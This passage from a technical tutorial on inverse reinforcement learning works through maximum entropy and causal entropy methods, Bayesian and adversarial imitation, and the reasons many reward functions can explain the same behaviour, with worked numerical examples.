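The multipliers $w$ act as reward weights. Trajectories with equal reward $w\cdot\phi(\tau)$ are equally likely, and a trajectory's probability grows exponentially with its reward, just as an action's probability grows exponentially with its value under a soft-optimal policy.

### The likelihood gradient

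The weights that make the expectations match are also the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. Under this distribution, the average log-likelihood of the demonstrations is $L(w)=w\cdot\hat\mu_E-\log Z(w)$. The derivative of $\log Z(w)$ is $\sum_\tau p(\tau)\phi(\tau)$, which is the learner's own feature expectations $\mu(w)$, so

$$\nabla L(w)=\hat\mu_E-\mu(w).$$

The reward step raises the weight of any feature that the expert collects more of than the learner does, and lowers the weight of any feature that the expert collects less of. Every local maximum of the likelihood is also a global maximum, so small steps in this direction lead to weights that maximize the likelihood.

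We can illustrate this with the three policies from the previous section by treating each as a single deterministic trajectory. A has features (4, 0), B has (0, 3), C has (0, 0), and the expert's average features are (2, 1). The weights in the table start at zero and change by 0.2 times the gradient at each step.

| Step | Weights | Probabilities of A, B, C | Learner's features | Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
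| 0 | (0, 0) | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | (1.33, 1.00) | (0.67, 0) |
| 1 | (0.133, 0) | 0.46, 0.27, 0.27 | (1.84, 0.81) | (0.16, 0.19) |
| 2 | (0.165, 0.038) | 0.48, 0.28, 0.25 | (1.91, 0.83) | (0.09, 0.17) |
| Limit | (0.275, 0.231) | 0.50, 0.33, 0.17 | (2.00, 1.00) | (0, 0) |

We can also calculate the limit directly in this small case. The only probabilities that match the expert are 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C, the same as in the max-margin mixture. A is three times as likely as C, so $\exp(4w_1)=3$ and $w_1=\tfrac14\ln 3\approx0.275$. B is twice as likely as C, so $w_2=\tfrac13\ln 2\approx0.231$.

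Abbeel and Ng's weights shrank to zero for the same expert, because zero is the only linear reward that makes the expert optimal. In the maximum entropy model, the expert need not be optimal, and B and C are inferior trajectories that the expert sometimes takes.

The opposite problem arises if every demonstration is A, because matching then requires a probability of exactly one for A, and the first weight grows without limit. This can happen by chance when there are few demonstrations. The 2008 paper notes that allowing for some error in the measured feature expectations has the same effect as penalising large weights, which keeps them finite.

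### Where the single answer comes from

The weights of (0.275, 0.231) depend on both the demonstrations and the exponential rule, which is an assumption about how the expert chooses. If the expert instead chose trajectories with probability proportional to one plus their reward, weights of (0.5, 0.333) would produce the same probabilities. A unit of the first feature would then be worth 1.5 times as much to the expert as a unit of the second, compared with 1.2 times under the exponential rule.

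The small feature set also fixes C's reward at zero, because C has no features. If each trajectory had its own reward, the probabilities would determine only the differences between rewards. A's reward would be 1.10 above C's and B's would be 0.69 above C's, but adding any constant to all three would leave the probabilities unchanged.

The result also depends on which other trajectories the expert could have taken. Suppose there is a fourth trajectory, D, with features (4, 3), and the expert still averages (2, 1). Many distributions now match that average. The one with the highest entropy has weights of (0, −0.231) and gives A and C a probability of one third each, and B and D one sixth each. The second weight has changed sign, although the expert's average has not, because an expert who valued the second feature would have taken D more often. Even if D never appeared in the demonstrations,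 the model would give it a probability of one sixth, because the reward step uses only the feature averages. Adding a third feature present only in D would let the reward step penalise it.

### Predicting taxi routes

The 2008 paper tested the method on more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh. The road network had over 300,000 segments, and 22 features described each route by its road types, speeds, lanes and turns. The researchers fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the other 7,403.

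The maximum entropy model's predicted route covered, on average, 78.8 per cent of the distance that the driver took. Choosing the fastest route gave 72.4 per cent, and a maximum-margin method gave 75.3. The next best model chooses an action at each junction with probability proportional to $\exp Q^*(s,a)$, where $Q^*$ is the value of the best route after that action. Its most probable routes scored 77.3 per cent, and the highest-reward routes under its learned weights scored 77.7. The maximum entropy model's lead over it was small but statistically significant. The difference was clearer in the probabilities, where the maximum entropy model gave a typical recorded route nearly three times the probability that the other model did. These results are good evidence that the maximum entropy model predicts drivers well, but weaker evidence that its weights are the drivers' real preferences, which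 nobody could observe.

The paper explains with an example why the junction-by-junction model does worse. Three equally good routes lead to a destination, and two of them share their first road. The junction model gives the separate route one half and the other two one quarter each, and these shares change on the return trip. Maximum entropy gives each route one third in both directions. But counting whole routes can also produce the wrong shares. If one of two equal roads splits halfway into two nearly identical lanes, its share rises from one half to two thirds, although drivers have no new reason to prefer it.

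### Random transitions and causal entropy

When actions have uncertain outcomes, a trajectory depends partly on chance. The 2008 paper used an approximation that multiplied $\exp(w\cdot\phi(\tau))$ by the probabilities of the trajectory's transitions, assuming that randomness has little effect on behaviour.

Gleave and Toyer show what can go wrong with an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis. A traveller can take a long, safe road to a goal or try a shortcut, which reaches the goal half the time and otherwise ends in a bad state. The goal has a reward of 1 and the bad state −100. Without discounting, the safe trajectory has a weight of $e\approx2.72$, the successful shortcut half of that, and the failed shortcut almost nothing. The approximation therefore gives the shortcut a probability of one third and implies that it practically always succeeds, which no real policy could achieve.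 Lowering the bad state's reward further does not reduce this probability. If a real traveller always took the safe road, the learner would have to fit this behaviour some other way, perhaps with a reward for being on the long road.

The error arises because the entropy of a trajectory is the sum of the entropy of the agent's actions and the entropy of the transitions. Maximising the total favours actions with unpredictable results. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning*, a 2018 survey, calls the unwanted transition entropy "bonus entropy".

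In *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010) proposed maximising only the entropy of the actions. This *causal entropy* is the $H(\pi)$ in the definition of a soft-optimal policy. "Causal" means that the probability of an action may depend on past and present states but not on future ones. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies the principle of maximum causal entropy to models of very large populations of interacting agents.

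A soft-optimal policy makes $Q(s,a)-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ equal for every action in a state. If we call this shared value $V(s)$, the requirement that probabilities sum to one gives the *soft Bellman equation*:

$$V(s)=\log\sum_a\exp Q(s,a),\qquad Q(s,a)=r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The ordinary Bellman equation, which describes an optimal policy, has $\max_a Q(s,a)$ in place of the logarithm. In the soft version, $Q$ averages over an action's possible outcomes, so bad outcomes lower its value even when good ones are possible. The shortcut is worth $\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-100)=-49.5$, the safe road is worth 1, and the probability of taking the shortcut falls to about $10^{-22}$. When transitions are deterministic, causal entropy gives the same answer as the original method.

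The loop with causal entropy has three stages:

1. Solve the soft Bellman equation for the current reward, which gives the learner's policy.
2. Follow that policy forward from the starting states to calculate the learner's feature expectations.
3. Move the weights in the direction $\hat\mu_E-\mu(w)$, and return to the first stage.

Kang (2026) proves in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that the soft Bellman equation has a unique solution and that repeated substitution converges to it. Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma=0.99$, about 460 sweeps guarantee a hundredfold reduction in that error. The calculation starts again whenever the reward changes.

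The likelihood view also extends to nonlinear reward functions, such as neural networks. The gradient then compares how the reward's parameters affect the expert's total reward and the learner's. Gleave and Toyer point out that the feature-matching argument no longer applies, though the method still seems to work well in practice.

### The same model in economics

Economists had already derived the same calculation in a different way. In 1987, John Rust modelled people who always choose the action with the highest payoff, where payoffs include random shocks that an observer cannot see. If the shocks follow a Gumbel distribution, a standard distribution for the largest of many random values, the choices appear to the observer to have exactly the probabilities of a soft-optimal policy. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Explicit Policy Estimates* (Sanghvi, Usami and colleagues, 2021) proved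 that Rust's method and maximum causal entropy are equivalent when the reward is linear in the features.

Kang concludes that no record of states and actions can distinguish the two explanations. When a driver takes a slow road, the entropy model treats the choice as random variation, whereas Rust's model treats it as a good choice for reasons the observer does not know. The difference would matter to someone building a navigation system that corrects drivers' mistakes.

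### Keeping a distribution over rewards

Maximum likelihood returns a single reward even when the demonstrations barely favour it over others. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, which Ramachandran and Amir proposed in 2007, returns a probability for every possible reward. It begins with a prior $p(r)$, which describes how plausible each reward is before any demonstrations, and updates it with Bayes' rule:

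$$p(r\mid\text{demonstrations})\;\propto\;p(r)\prod_{(s,a)}\pi_r(a\mid s).$$

Here $\pi_r$ is the assumed behaviour of an expert with reward $r$. Ramachandran and Amir used the junction-by-junction model from the taxi comparison, but a soft-optimal policy would also work.

Suppose six demonstrations consist of three As, two Bs and one C, and all weights are equally plausible beforehand. With the exponential rule and a normal approximation, the estimate of the first weight is 0.275 with a standard deviation of 0.29, and the estimate of the second is 0.231 with a standard deviation of 0.41. These are the same best estimates as before, but either weight could easily be zero or negative. With 600 demonstrations in the same proportions, the standard deviations would be a tenth as large.

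More data cannot resolve every uncertainty about the reward. If each trajectory had its own reward, adding the same constant to all three rewards would leave the behaviour unchanged. The demonstrations therefore could not determine the constant, and its estimate would depend on the prior. The Bayesian method at least shows this uncertainty, which a single estimate would hide. It still depends on the assumed choice model, and it needs a lot of computation because it has to calculate the expert's expected behaviour for many candidate rewards. Gleave and Toyer wrote in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated it only in relatively simple environments.

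### Estimating the gradient from samples

In a large problem, even one reward can be too expensive to solve exactly. *Guided Cost Learning* (2016) avoids this by estimating the learner's half of the gradient from samples. It draws trajectories from a convenient distribution $q(\tau)$ and gives each one the weight

$$\frac{\exp r(\tau)}{q(\tau)},$$

where $r(\tau)$ is the trajectory's total reward. This procedure is called importance sampling. If we drew A, B and C equally often under the weights (0.275, 0.231), the three would count in the ratio 3:2:1, and their weighted average would be (2, 1), as it should be.

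The estimate is poor if $q$ rarely produces trajectories with high reward, so after each change to the reward, guided cost learning trains the sampling policy for a few steps on the new reward plus entropy. The policy need not be optimal, because the weights correct for the difference. Gleave and Toyer report that the method scaled to simulated robot control, but with several additions. For example, it mixed the trained policy with an approximation of the expert's trajectories, and used a reward network and penalties designed for reaching a goal. It also relies on the trajectory formula, which is sound only when transitions are deterministic.

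Researchers later reformulated guided cost learning as training a policy against a classifier that evaluates whole trajectories. This version performed poorly, partly because evaluating whole trajectories makes training harder.

### A classifier as the reward signal

Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation learning, also from 2016, classifies single state-action pairs. It is structured like a generative adversarial network, in which one network produces images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. The reward step trains a classifier $D(s,a)$ to give values near one for the expert's pairs and near zero for the learner's. The policy step then rewards the learner for pairs that the classifier classifies as the expert's. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (2018) explains that an image generator can learn from gradients that pass directly through the classifier, whereas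 the policy here learns by reinforcement learning, with the classifier's output as its reward.

Ho and Ermon reached this method by asking what inverse reinforcement learning followed by ordinary reinforcement learning achieves. They proved that the combination brings the learner's occupancy measure close to the expert's, and that the penalty on complicated cost functions determines how the method measures closeness. With no penalty, the match is exact, which is a bad goal when demonstrations are limited because the learner could never visit a state-action pair missing from them.

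We can work out what an ideal classifier does. Let $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ be the expert's and learner's occupancy measures, scaled to sum to one. At each state-action pair, the classifier's average log-likelihood is proportional to $\rho_E\log D+\rho_\pi\log(1-D)$, which is highest at

$$D^*(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)},\qquad \log\frac{D^*}{1-D^*}=\log\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

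The second expression, the log-odds, is positive where the expert goes more often than the learner and negative where it goes less often. Training the policy against this classifier reduces the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions that is zero only when they are equal. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) writes the full objective as

$$\min_\pi\;D_{JS}(\rho_\pi,\rho_E)-\lambda H(\pi),$$

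where $\lambda$ sets the size of the entropy bonus. Ho and Ermon report that the method outperformed its competitors by a wide margin on complex simulated control tasks.

### Why the final classifier is a poor reward

The classifier's score depends on the learner as well as the expert. The following table shows the ideal log-odds in the three-trajectory example, where the expert chooses A, B and C with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6.

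| Learner's probabilities of A, B, C | Log-odds for A, B, C |
|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.41, 0, −0.69 |
| 3/4, 1/8, 1/8 | −0.41, 0.98, 0.29 |
| 1/2, 1/3, 1/6 | 0, 0, 0 |

In the second row, A has the lowest score although it is the expert's most common choice, because this learner chooses it even more often than the expert does. In the last row, the learner matches the expert, so the classifier can't distinguish them and $D^*=1/2$ everywhere. A new soft-optimal learner trained on this final classifier's log-odds would choose all three trajectories equally often.

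When the learner's behaviour matches the expert's, the maximum entropy gradient is zero, but the reward weights stay at (0.275, 0.231), and a new learner trained on them would again choose A half the time. In adversarial imitation, by contrast, the reward is the difference between expert and learner, so it disappears when they match. Kang therefore describes this method as imitation, not as a way to recover a reward.

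In practice, the learner never matches the expert perfectly. An entropy bonus keeps its behavior somewhat more varied than the expert's, which leaves the classifier a small signal. Limited data and incomplete training cause other differences, but the signal from these reflects the flaws of one training run, so it is a poor guide for a new learner.

Even a constant reward can change behaviour if the learner can end the task early. Some implementations use $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, which is always positive and equals 0.69 at a perfect match, so the learner gains by keeping the task going. With $\log D$, which is always negative, it gains by finishing quickly. Gleave and Toyer report that a simulated hopping robot can look competent when trained only on a fixed positive reward for each step until it falls. A good result on such a task may therefore be poor evidence of what the classifier learned.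 Gleave and Toyer recommend comparing algorithms on tasks of fixed length.

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, a later method, includes the policy's action probabilities in the classifier so that a usable score remains after the policy's behaviour matches the demonstrations.

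## Why many rewards explain the same behaviour

The methods described so far return a single reward, but many others would usually explain the demonstrations just as well. The *feasible reward set* contains every reward that is consistent with the expert's behaviour. What belongs in it depends on the *choice model*, the rule that the learner assumes the expert follows when turning a reward into actions. If the choice model $f$ gives the policy $f(r)$ for each reward $r$, and the expert's policy is $\pi_E$, the set is

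$$\{\,r : f(r)=\pi_E\,\}.$$

Many rewards can explain the same behaviour for four reasons. An optimal expert shows which action is best in each state, but not by how much. Some changes to a reward leave every choice unchanged. The expert may never visit parts of the environment. The learner also may not know how the expert's choices depend on the reward, in which case it can mistake an error for a preference, or the reverse.

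More demonstrations do little to reduce most of this ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, therefore study the case of unlimited data, where the learner knows exactly what the expert does in every state the expert visits. They call a reward *partially identifiable* if several candidates remain even with unlimited data.

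### Ng and Russell's condition for an optimal expert

Consider a traveller at a place A. A direct move pays 1 and ends the trip. A detour pays 0 and leads to B, where the only available move pays 2 and ends the trip. With a discount factor of 0.9, the direct move returns 1 and the detour returns 0 + 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, so an optimal traveller takes the detour. An observer who knows the map but not the payments can conclude only that

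$$r_{\text{detour}}+0.9\,r_B\;\ge\;r_{\text{direct}}.$$

This is one inequality for three unknown numbers, and half of all possible combinations satisfy it.

Ng and Russell derived the general version of this inequality in 2000. Suppose the expert always takes the action $\pi(s)$ in state $s$. The policy $\pi$ is optimal exactly when no single departure from it increases the return, that is, when $Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))\ge Q^\pi(s,a)$ for every state $s$ and action $a$. Here $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return from taking $a$ in state $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.

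To turn this into a condition on the reward, list the rewards of the expert's own actions in a vector $r_\pi$, with one entry for each state, and put the transition probabilities under those actions in a matrix $P_\pi$. The expert's values then satisfy $V=r_\pi+\gamma P_\pi V$, which gives $V=(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r_\pi$. For any other action $a$, with rewards $r_a$ and transitions $P_a$, optimality requires $r_\pi+\gamma P_\pi V\ge r_a+\gamma P_a V$ in every state. Substituting for $V$ gives

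$$r_\pi-r_a+\gamma\,(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r_\pi\;\ge\;0\qquad\text{for every action } a.$$

Choi and Kim (2011) state the condition in this form in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Oh derives a version for a robotics course in which the reward depends only on the state. In that case, $r_\pi$ and $r_a$ are the same vector $r$ and cancel out, leaving $(P_\pi-P_a)(I-\gamma P_\pi)^{-1}r\ge0$. The inverse matrix converts rewards into long-run values, and $P_\pi-P_a$ is the difference in next-state probabilities between the expert's action and the other action.

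A reward of zero everywhere satisfies the condition, because both sides are zero. So does any constant reward $c$. Every state then has the value $c/(1-\gamma)$, so it doesn't matter where an action leads. All the inequalities hold as equalities, and every policy is optimal. This argument assumes that the process never ends, or that the final state gives the same constant reward forever. In the traveller's problem, where nothing follows the end of the trip, a constant reward of −1 would make the detour worse, with a value of −1.9 compared with −1 for the direct move.

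Infinitely many less trivial rewards also satisfy the condition. The condition is linear, so adding two feasible rewards, or multiplying one by a positive number, gives another feasible reward.

### The margin and sparsity remedies

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* calls this problem "degeneracy" and offers two rules of thumb for choosing among the solutions. One is to prefer rewards under which departing from the expert's policy would be as costly as possible, which rules out zero and constant rewards because departures from the policy cost nothing under them. The other is to prefer rewards that are zero in most places. Choi and Kim combine the two in one optimisation problem:

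$$\max_r\;\sum_s\sum_{a\ne\pi(s)}\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi(s))-Q^\pi(s,a)\big]-\lambda\sum_{s,a}|r(s,a)|,$$

subject to Ng and Russell's inequalities and a limit $R_{\max}$ on the size of each reward. Without the limit, multiplying the reward by ten would make every gap ten times as wide, and the problem might have no solution. Ng and Russell's original version counts only the gap to the second-best action in each state. Choi and Kim add up all the gaps instead, because the original can fail when several policies are optimal. The weight $\lambda$ controls how strongly the method favours zeros.

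In the traveller's problem, these preferences select rewards that differ from the true one. With a limit of 1 on each reward, the objective is $r_{\text{detour}}+0.9\,r_B-r_{\text{direct}}$ minus the penalty. If $\lambda$ is below 0.9, the solution is −1 for the direct move, 1 for the detour and 1 for B. If $\lambda$ is between 0.9 and 1, B's reward drops to zero, and if it is above 1, all three rewards are zero. The true reward, scaled to fit the same limit, is 0.5 for the direct move, 0 for the detour and 1 for B.

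The method finds rewards that explain the detour but differ from the traveller's true rewards. It assigns a high reward to the detour itself, which is worth nothing to the traveller. With the stronger penalty, it assigns no reward to B, the traveller's only reason for taking the detour. The margin is 2.9 under the reward learned with the weaker penalty and 0.4 under the true reward. Preferring a wide margin is reasonable when the aim is to reproduce the expert's policy, but nothing about the traveller's behaviour suggests that the true margin is wide. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* notes that Ng and Russell thought other rules might be useful.

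### Rescaling and potential shaping

Even an observer who knew how the expert ranks every possible policy could not recover the reward, because some changes to a reward leave that ranking unchanged.

In the general form of the model, a soft-optimal expert maximises $V(\pi)+\tau H(\pi)$, where the *temperature* $\tau$ sets how much the expert values varied behaviour. The simplest way to get another reward that explains the same behaviour is to multiply every reward and the temperature by the same positive number. This multiplies the whole objective by that number, so the best policy stays the same. Multiplying the rewards alone would change the expert's behaviour, as noted earlier. We can therefore infer only the ratio of reward to temperature from behaviour. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus, 2026)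 follows the usual practice of setting $\tau=1$. A reward of 2 then means twice the expert's temperature, so it can't be compared with the rewards of a less consistent expert.

*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell introduced it in 1999 as a way to add helpful hints to a reward without changing the best policy. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state, and replace the reward with

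$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $s'$ is the next state. To see why this preserves the ranking, add up the extra terms along a trajectory:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

Each step adds $\gamma^{t+1}\Phi(s_{t+1})$, and the next step subtracts the same amount, so only the first potential is left. Every trajectory that starts in $s_0$ therefore loses $\Phi(s_0)$, whatever the agent does. The values of all policies fall by the same amount, so their ranking does not change. If the task can end, the final state must have a potential of zero, or the last term would remain.

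In the traveller's problem, let B have a potential of 5 and let A and the end of the trip have potentials of zero. The detour's reward rises by 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and B's reward falls by 5, from 2 to −3. The detour still returns 4.5 − 0.9 × 3 = 1.8, and the direct move still returns 1. The two changes cancel because the loss of 5 comes one step later, and a discount factor of 0.9 reduces it to 4.5.

B has the highest reward on the map under the original reward function, and the detour is neutral. The shaped function instead gives B the lowest reward and the detour a positive reward. We cannot tell the two functions apart by observing this traveller on this map.

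Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of shaping if the process never ends. For example, with a discount factor of 0.9, giving every state a potential of −10 adds 10 − 0.9 × 10 = 1 to every reward.

### What a soft-optimal policy determines

Shaping never changes a soft-optimal policy, since it does not affect entropy. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that shaping is the only remaining ambiguity in the reward if the expert is soft-optimal and the learner knows the expert's policy, the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the temperature.

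The result follows from two equations in the previous section. A soft-optimal policy satisfies $\log\pi(a\mid s)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$, and $Q(s,a)$ is the reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Together they give

$$r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)+V(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s').$$

The policy determines the first term on the right but not $V$. If we replace $V$ in the formula with any function $v$, the resulting reward $r$ satisfies $r(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s')=\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)$. Taking the exponential of both sides, summing over actions and taking the logarithm gives $v(s)$ on the right, because the probabilities sum to one. So $v$ solves the soft Bellman equation for this reward. The equation has only one solution, so $v$ is the value function and $\pi$ is the soft-optimal policy. Two rewards that fit the same policy can therefore differ only through their value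 functions, by a potential shaping with $\Phi=V-V'$.

Cao and colleagues also give a quick way to count how many numbers in the reward the policy leaves undetermined. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward consists of $nk$ numbers. The policy has $k-1$ independent probabilities in each state, or $n(k-1)$ in all, which leaves $n$ numbers undetermined, one potential for each state. On Abbeel and Ng's grid of 16,384 cells with four actions, the reward has 65,536 numbers, and a perfectly known policy would leave 16,384 of them undetermined.

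Setting $v=0$ gives the simplest reward that fits, $r(s,a)=\log\pi(a\mid s)$. A soft-optimal traveller takes the detour with probability 0.69 and the direct move with probability 0.31, so this reward is −0.37 for the detour, −1.17 for the direct move and 0 for the only move at B. The table compares it with the other rewards found so far.

| Reward | Direct move | Detour | B | Return of direct move | Return of detour |
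|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Shaped | 1 | 4.5 | −3 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Log of the policy | −1.17 | −0.37 | 0 | −1.17 | −0.37 |
| Largest margin | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | 1.9 |

All four rewards make the detour optimal. In the first three rows, the detour is better by exactly 0.8, the difference that can be inferred from a soft-optimal traveller's choice probabilities. The largest-margin reward would make such a traveller take the detour 95 per cent of the time, so it is feasible only if the expert is optimal rather than soft-optimal.

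Occasional mistakes are therefore informative. Skalse and colleagues describe exactly what an optimal expert leaves open. If the expert uses every optimal action, the feasible rewards have the form

$$r(s,a)=\Psi(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,\Psi(s')-g(s,a),$$

where $\Psi$ is any function of the state, and $g$ is zero for the best actions and any positive number for the others. The formula for a soft-optimal expert is the same, except that $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$ takes the place of $g(s,a)$. A soft-optimal expert shows how much worse each inferior action is, and an optimal expert shows only that it is worse. If the expert might be ignoring some actions that are equally good, $g$ can be zero for those too, and the zero reward is feasible again.

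The result for soft-optimal experts depends on the entropy term. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2023), in *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced entropy with other measures that also favour varied behaviour. In their example, there is one state with two actions, worth 0 and 2. With entropy, the expert takes the better action with probability 0.88, and the observer can infer the difference of 2. With a penalty on the squared probabilities, the expert always takes the better action, and the other action's reward could be anything up to 1 without changing the behaviour. In general, any action that the expert never takes could have a lower reward than the observer thinks. Assuming that every action has some chance of being taken rules this out, but for real people that assumption is only an approximation.

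There is another ambiguity when the reward can depend on the next state. If an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 10 in one and 0 in the other gives the expert the same expected reward as 5 in both. Skalse and colleagues call this kind of change *S′-redistribution*. The ambiguity disappears if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

### When the ambiguity matters

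Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that two rewards rank all policies in an environment in the same order if and only if one can be turned into the other by positive rescaling, potential shaping and S′-redistribution. A soft-optimal expert's exact policy determines the reward up to these transformations. So if the choice model is right, every reward that explains the policy ranks the policies in that environment correctly.

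Skalse and colleagues conclude that ambiguity is a problem only if the candidate rewards lead to different answers to the question at hand. Any of the first three rewards in the table can be used to plan the traveller's route on the same map, but not to find out whether the traveller likes B. The next section covers the further difficulties that arise when the map changes.

Economists often remove the remaining freedom by *normalisation*, which fixes the reward of one reference action in each state, such as setting the reward for not buying anything to zero. If the direct move and the move at B both have a reward of zero, the detour's reward must be 0.8. This answer is unique, but its accuracy depends on the assumption about the reference action. Van der Laan and colleagues show that some questions don't need a normalisation. Because shaping lowers the value of every policy by the same amount,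 the logarithm of the observed policy is enough to calculate how much better one policy is than another.

Restricting the form of the reward can also single out one reward. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that if the expert's reward is a weighted sum of chosen features, and no combination of the features amounts to a potential shaping, then only one reward in that family fits a soft-optimal expert. In the traveller's problem, two of the three numbers are free, so the condition on the features can hold for a family with one unknown weight but not for one with two independent weights. An engineer who knows the transition probabilities can check this condition. It is harder to check that the expert's reward is a weighted sum of those features, since a reward outside the family may fit the policy equally well.

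### States the expert never visits

The results above assume that the learner knows the expert's policy in every state, but demonstrations show only what the expert does in the states they contain.

With unlimited data, this hardly matters for a soft-optimal expert. The expert has some chance of choosing every action, so it eventually reaches every reachable state. Skalse and colleagues show that the demonstrations then narrow down the reward as far as the policy itself would, except in parts of the environment that are unreachable from the starting states. But real data sets are limited. An action that is ten units worse than the alternative has odds of about 1 in 22,000, so a few hundred demonstrations cannot show whether it is ten or twenty units worse.

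An optimal expert may avoid large parts of the environment forever. Suppose the reward at B is only 1. The detour then has a return of 0.9, so an optimal traveller always takes the direct move and never visits B. If the observer knows that the direct move has a reward of 1, the remaining condition is $r_{\text{detour}}+0.9\,r_B\le1$. The reward at B could be 100, as long as the detour's reward is −89 or lower. Skalse and colleagues describe the same general pattern, in which the reward in unvisited states can be almost anything, but the rewards on the way there may have to be low enough to keep the expert away.

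In practice, the learner uses its features to fill these gaps. This worked on Abbeel and Ng's grid, where the features matched the true reward. On a real road network, however, a learner might infer from a driver's use of wide streets that the driver would also like a wide street in a district they always avoid. The demonstrations would not show whether something else about the district, such as its crime rate, kept the driver away.

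### Preferences or mistakes

All of these results assume a known choice model, but nobody knows exactly how people's preferences determine their actions. Suppose a traveller always takes the direct move. They may dislike B, or they may be someone who would enjoy B but looks only one step ahead and chooses an immediate reward of 1 over 0. A navigation system should leave the first traveller alone and send the second to B, although both behave identically.

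Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that observation can never settle such cases. They attribute behaviour to two hidden causes, the reward and the *planner*. The planner is a function that takes a reward and returns a policy, and it contains all of a person's rationality and biases. An observer sees only the policy. They assume the observer already knows it perfectly, so there is nothing left to learn by watching.

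Armstrong and Mindermann point out that every reward fits every policy. For any policy, there is a planner that returns that policy whatever reward it is given, so behaviour alone doesn't rule out any reward. Acting despite this ambiguity is risky. Using a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever policy a would-be helper follows, there is a reward under which its shortfall from the best policy is at least half the worst possible shortfall.

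A natural objection is that such a planner is contrived, and that scientists deal with contrived explanations by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann take this seriously. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that produces an object. A pair of planner and reward cannot be much simpler than the policy it explains, because running the planner on the reward produces the policy. Three useless pairs come close to this minimum:

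- a planner that ignores its reward, with a reward of zero everywhere;
- a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward, with a reward of 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else;
- a planner that takes the action with the lowest immediate reward, with a reward of −1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else.

Given the policy, each of these takes only a few more lines of code. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that a sensible account of a person should be much longer, because it has to include the strength of every bias. For example, it would have to explain why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. The policy also doesn't settle what counts as a mistake, since people from different cultures, and even the same person on different occasions, judge this differently.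 Armstrong and Mindermann call the claim that a sensible account must be longer a conjecture, and they support it only with examples.

The most damaging part of the argument does not depend on the conjecture. If we reverse the sign of the correct reward and have the correct planner reverse it again before planning, the behaviour is exactly the same and the program is barely longer. We therefore cannot use a preference for simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from the exact opposite.

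One weakness is that a program's length depends on the programming language, so someone could design a language in which the correct pair has the shortest description. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and limit their claim to languages in which basic operations, such as reversing a sign or finding a maximum, are short. This limit seems fair, because designing a language that favours the correct pair would require knowing in advance which pair is correct.

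### How much needs to be assumed

The argument shows that an observer has to assume something about people, but not how much. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a few minimal assumptions about planner and reward would let an observer infer the rest from enough data. They call these *normative assumptions*, because they concern what counts as reasonable behaviour and cannot come from observation. People often agree when they judge one another's wishes and mistakes, which suggests that they share such assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann also mention an early attempt to automate these judgements, which starts with a flexible, nearly soft-optimal planner and adjusts it to fit a person who makes systematic errors.

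The obvious assumption to add is that people usually choose well by their own standards. This rules out the reversed pair, under which a competent person would constantly fail. It does not rule out the pair with zero reward or the pair that rewards a person for whatever they do, because the person makes no mistakes under either. Excluding these also requires an assumption about the reward, such as that it depends on a few features like travel time and road type. The 2008 study of Pittsburgh taxi drivers made both assumptions by combining a maximum entropy model with 22 road features.

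So modest assumptions can be enough to avoid absurd answers. Showing that they give accurate answers is harder, because the standard choice models are certainly wrong in detail. Skalse and Abate cite work by Orsini and colleagues that found detectable differences between human data and data generated from these models. The models also treat mistakes as independent, whereas people tend to repeat theirs. Suppose the short-sighted traveller takes the direct move on ten trips in a row. A soft-optimal model with the true reward gives this a probability of about 1 in 120,000, so a learner that assumes this model is correct will infer that the traveller dislikes B.

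### Learning with the wrong choice model

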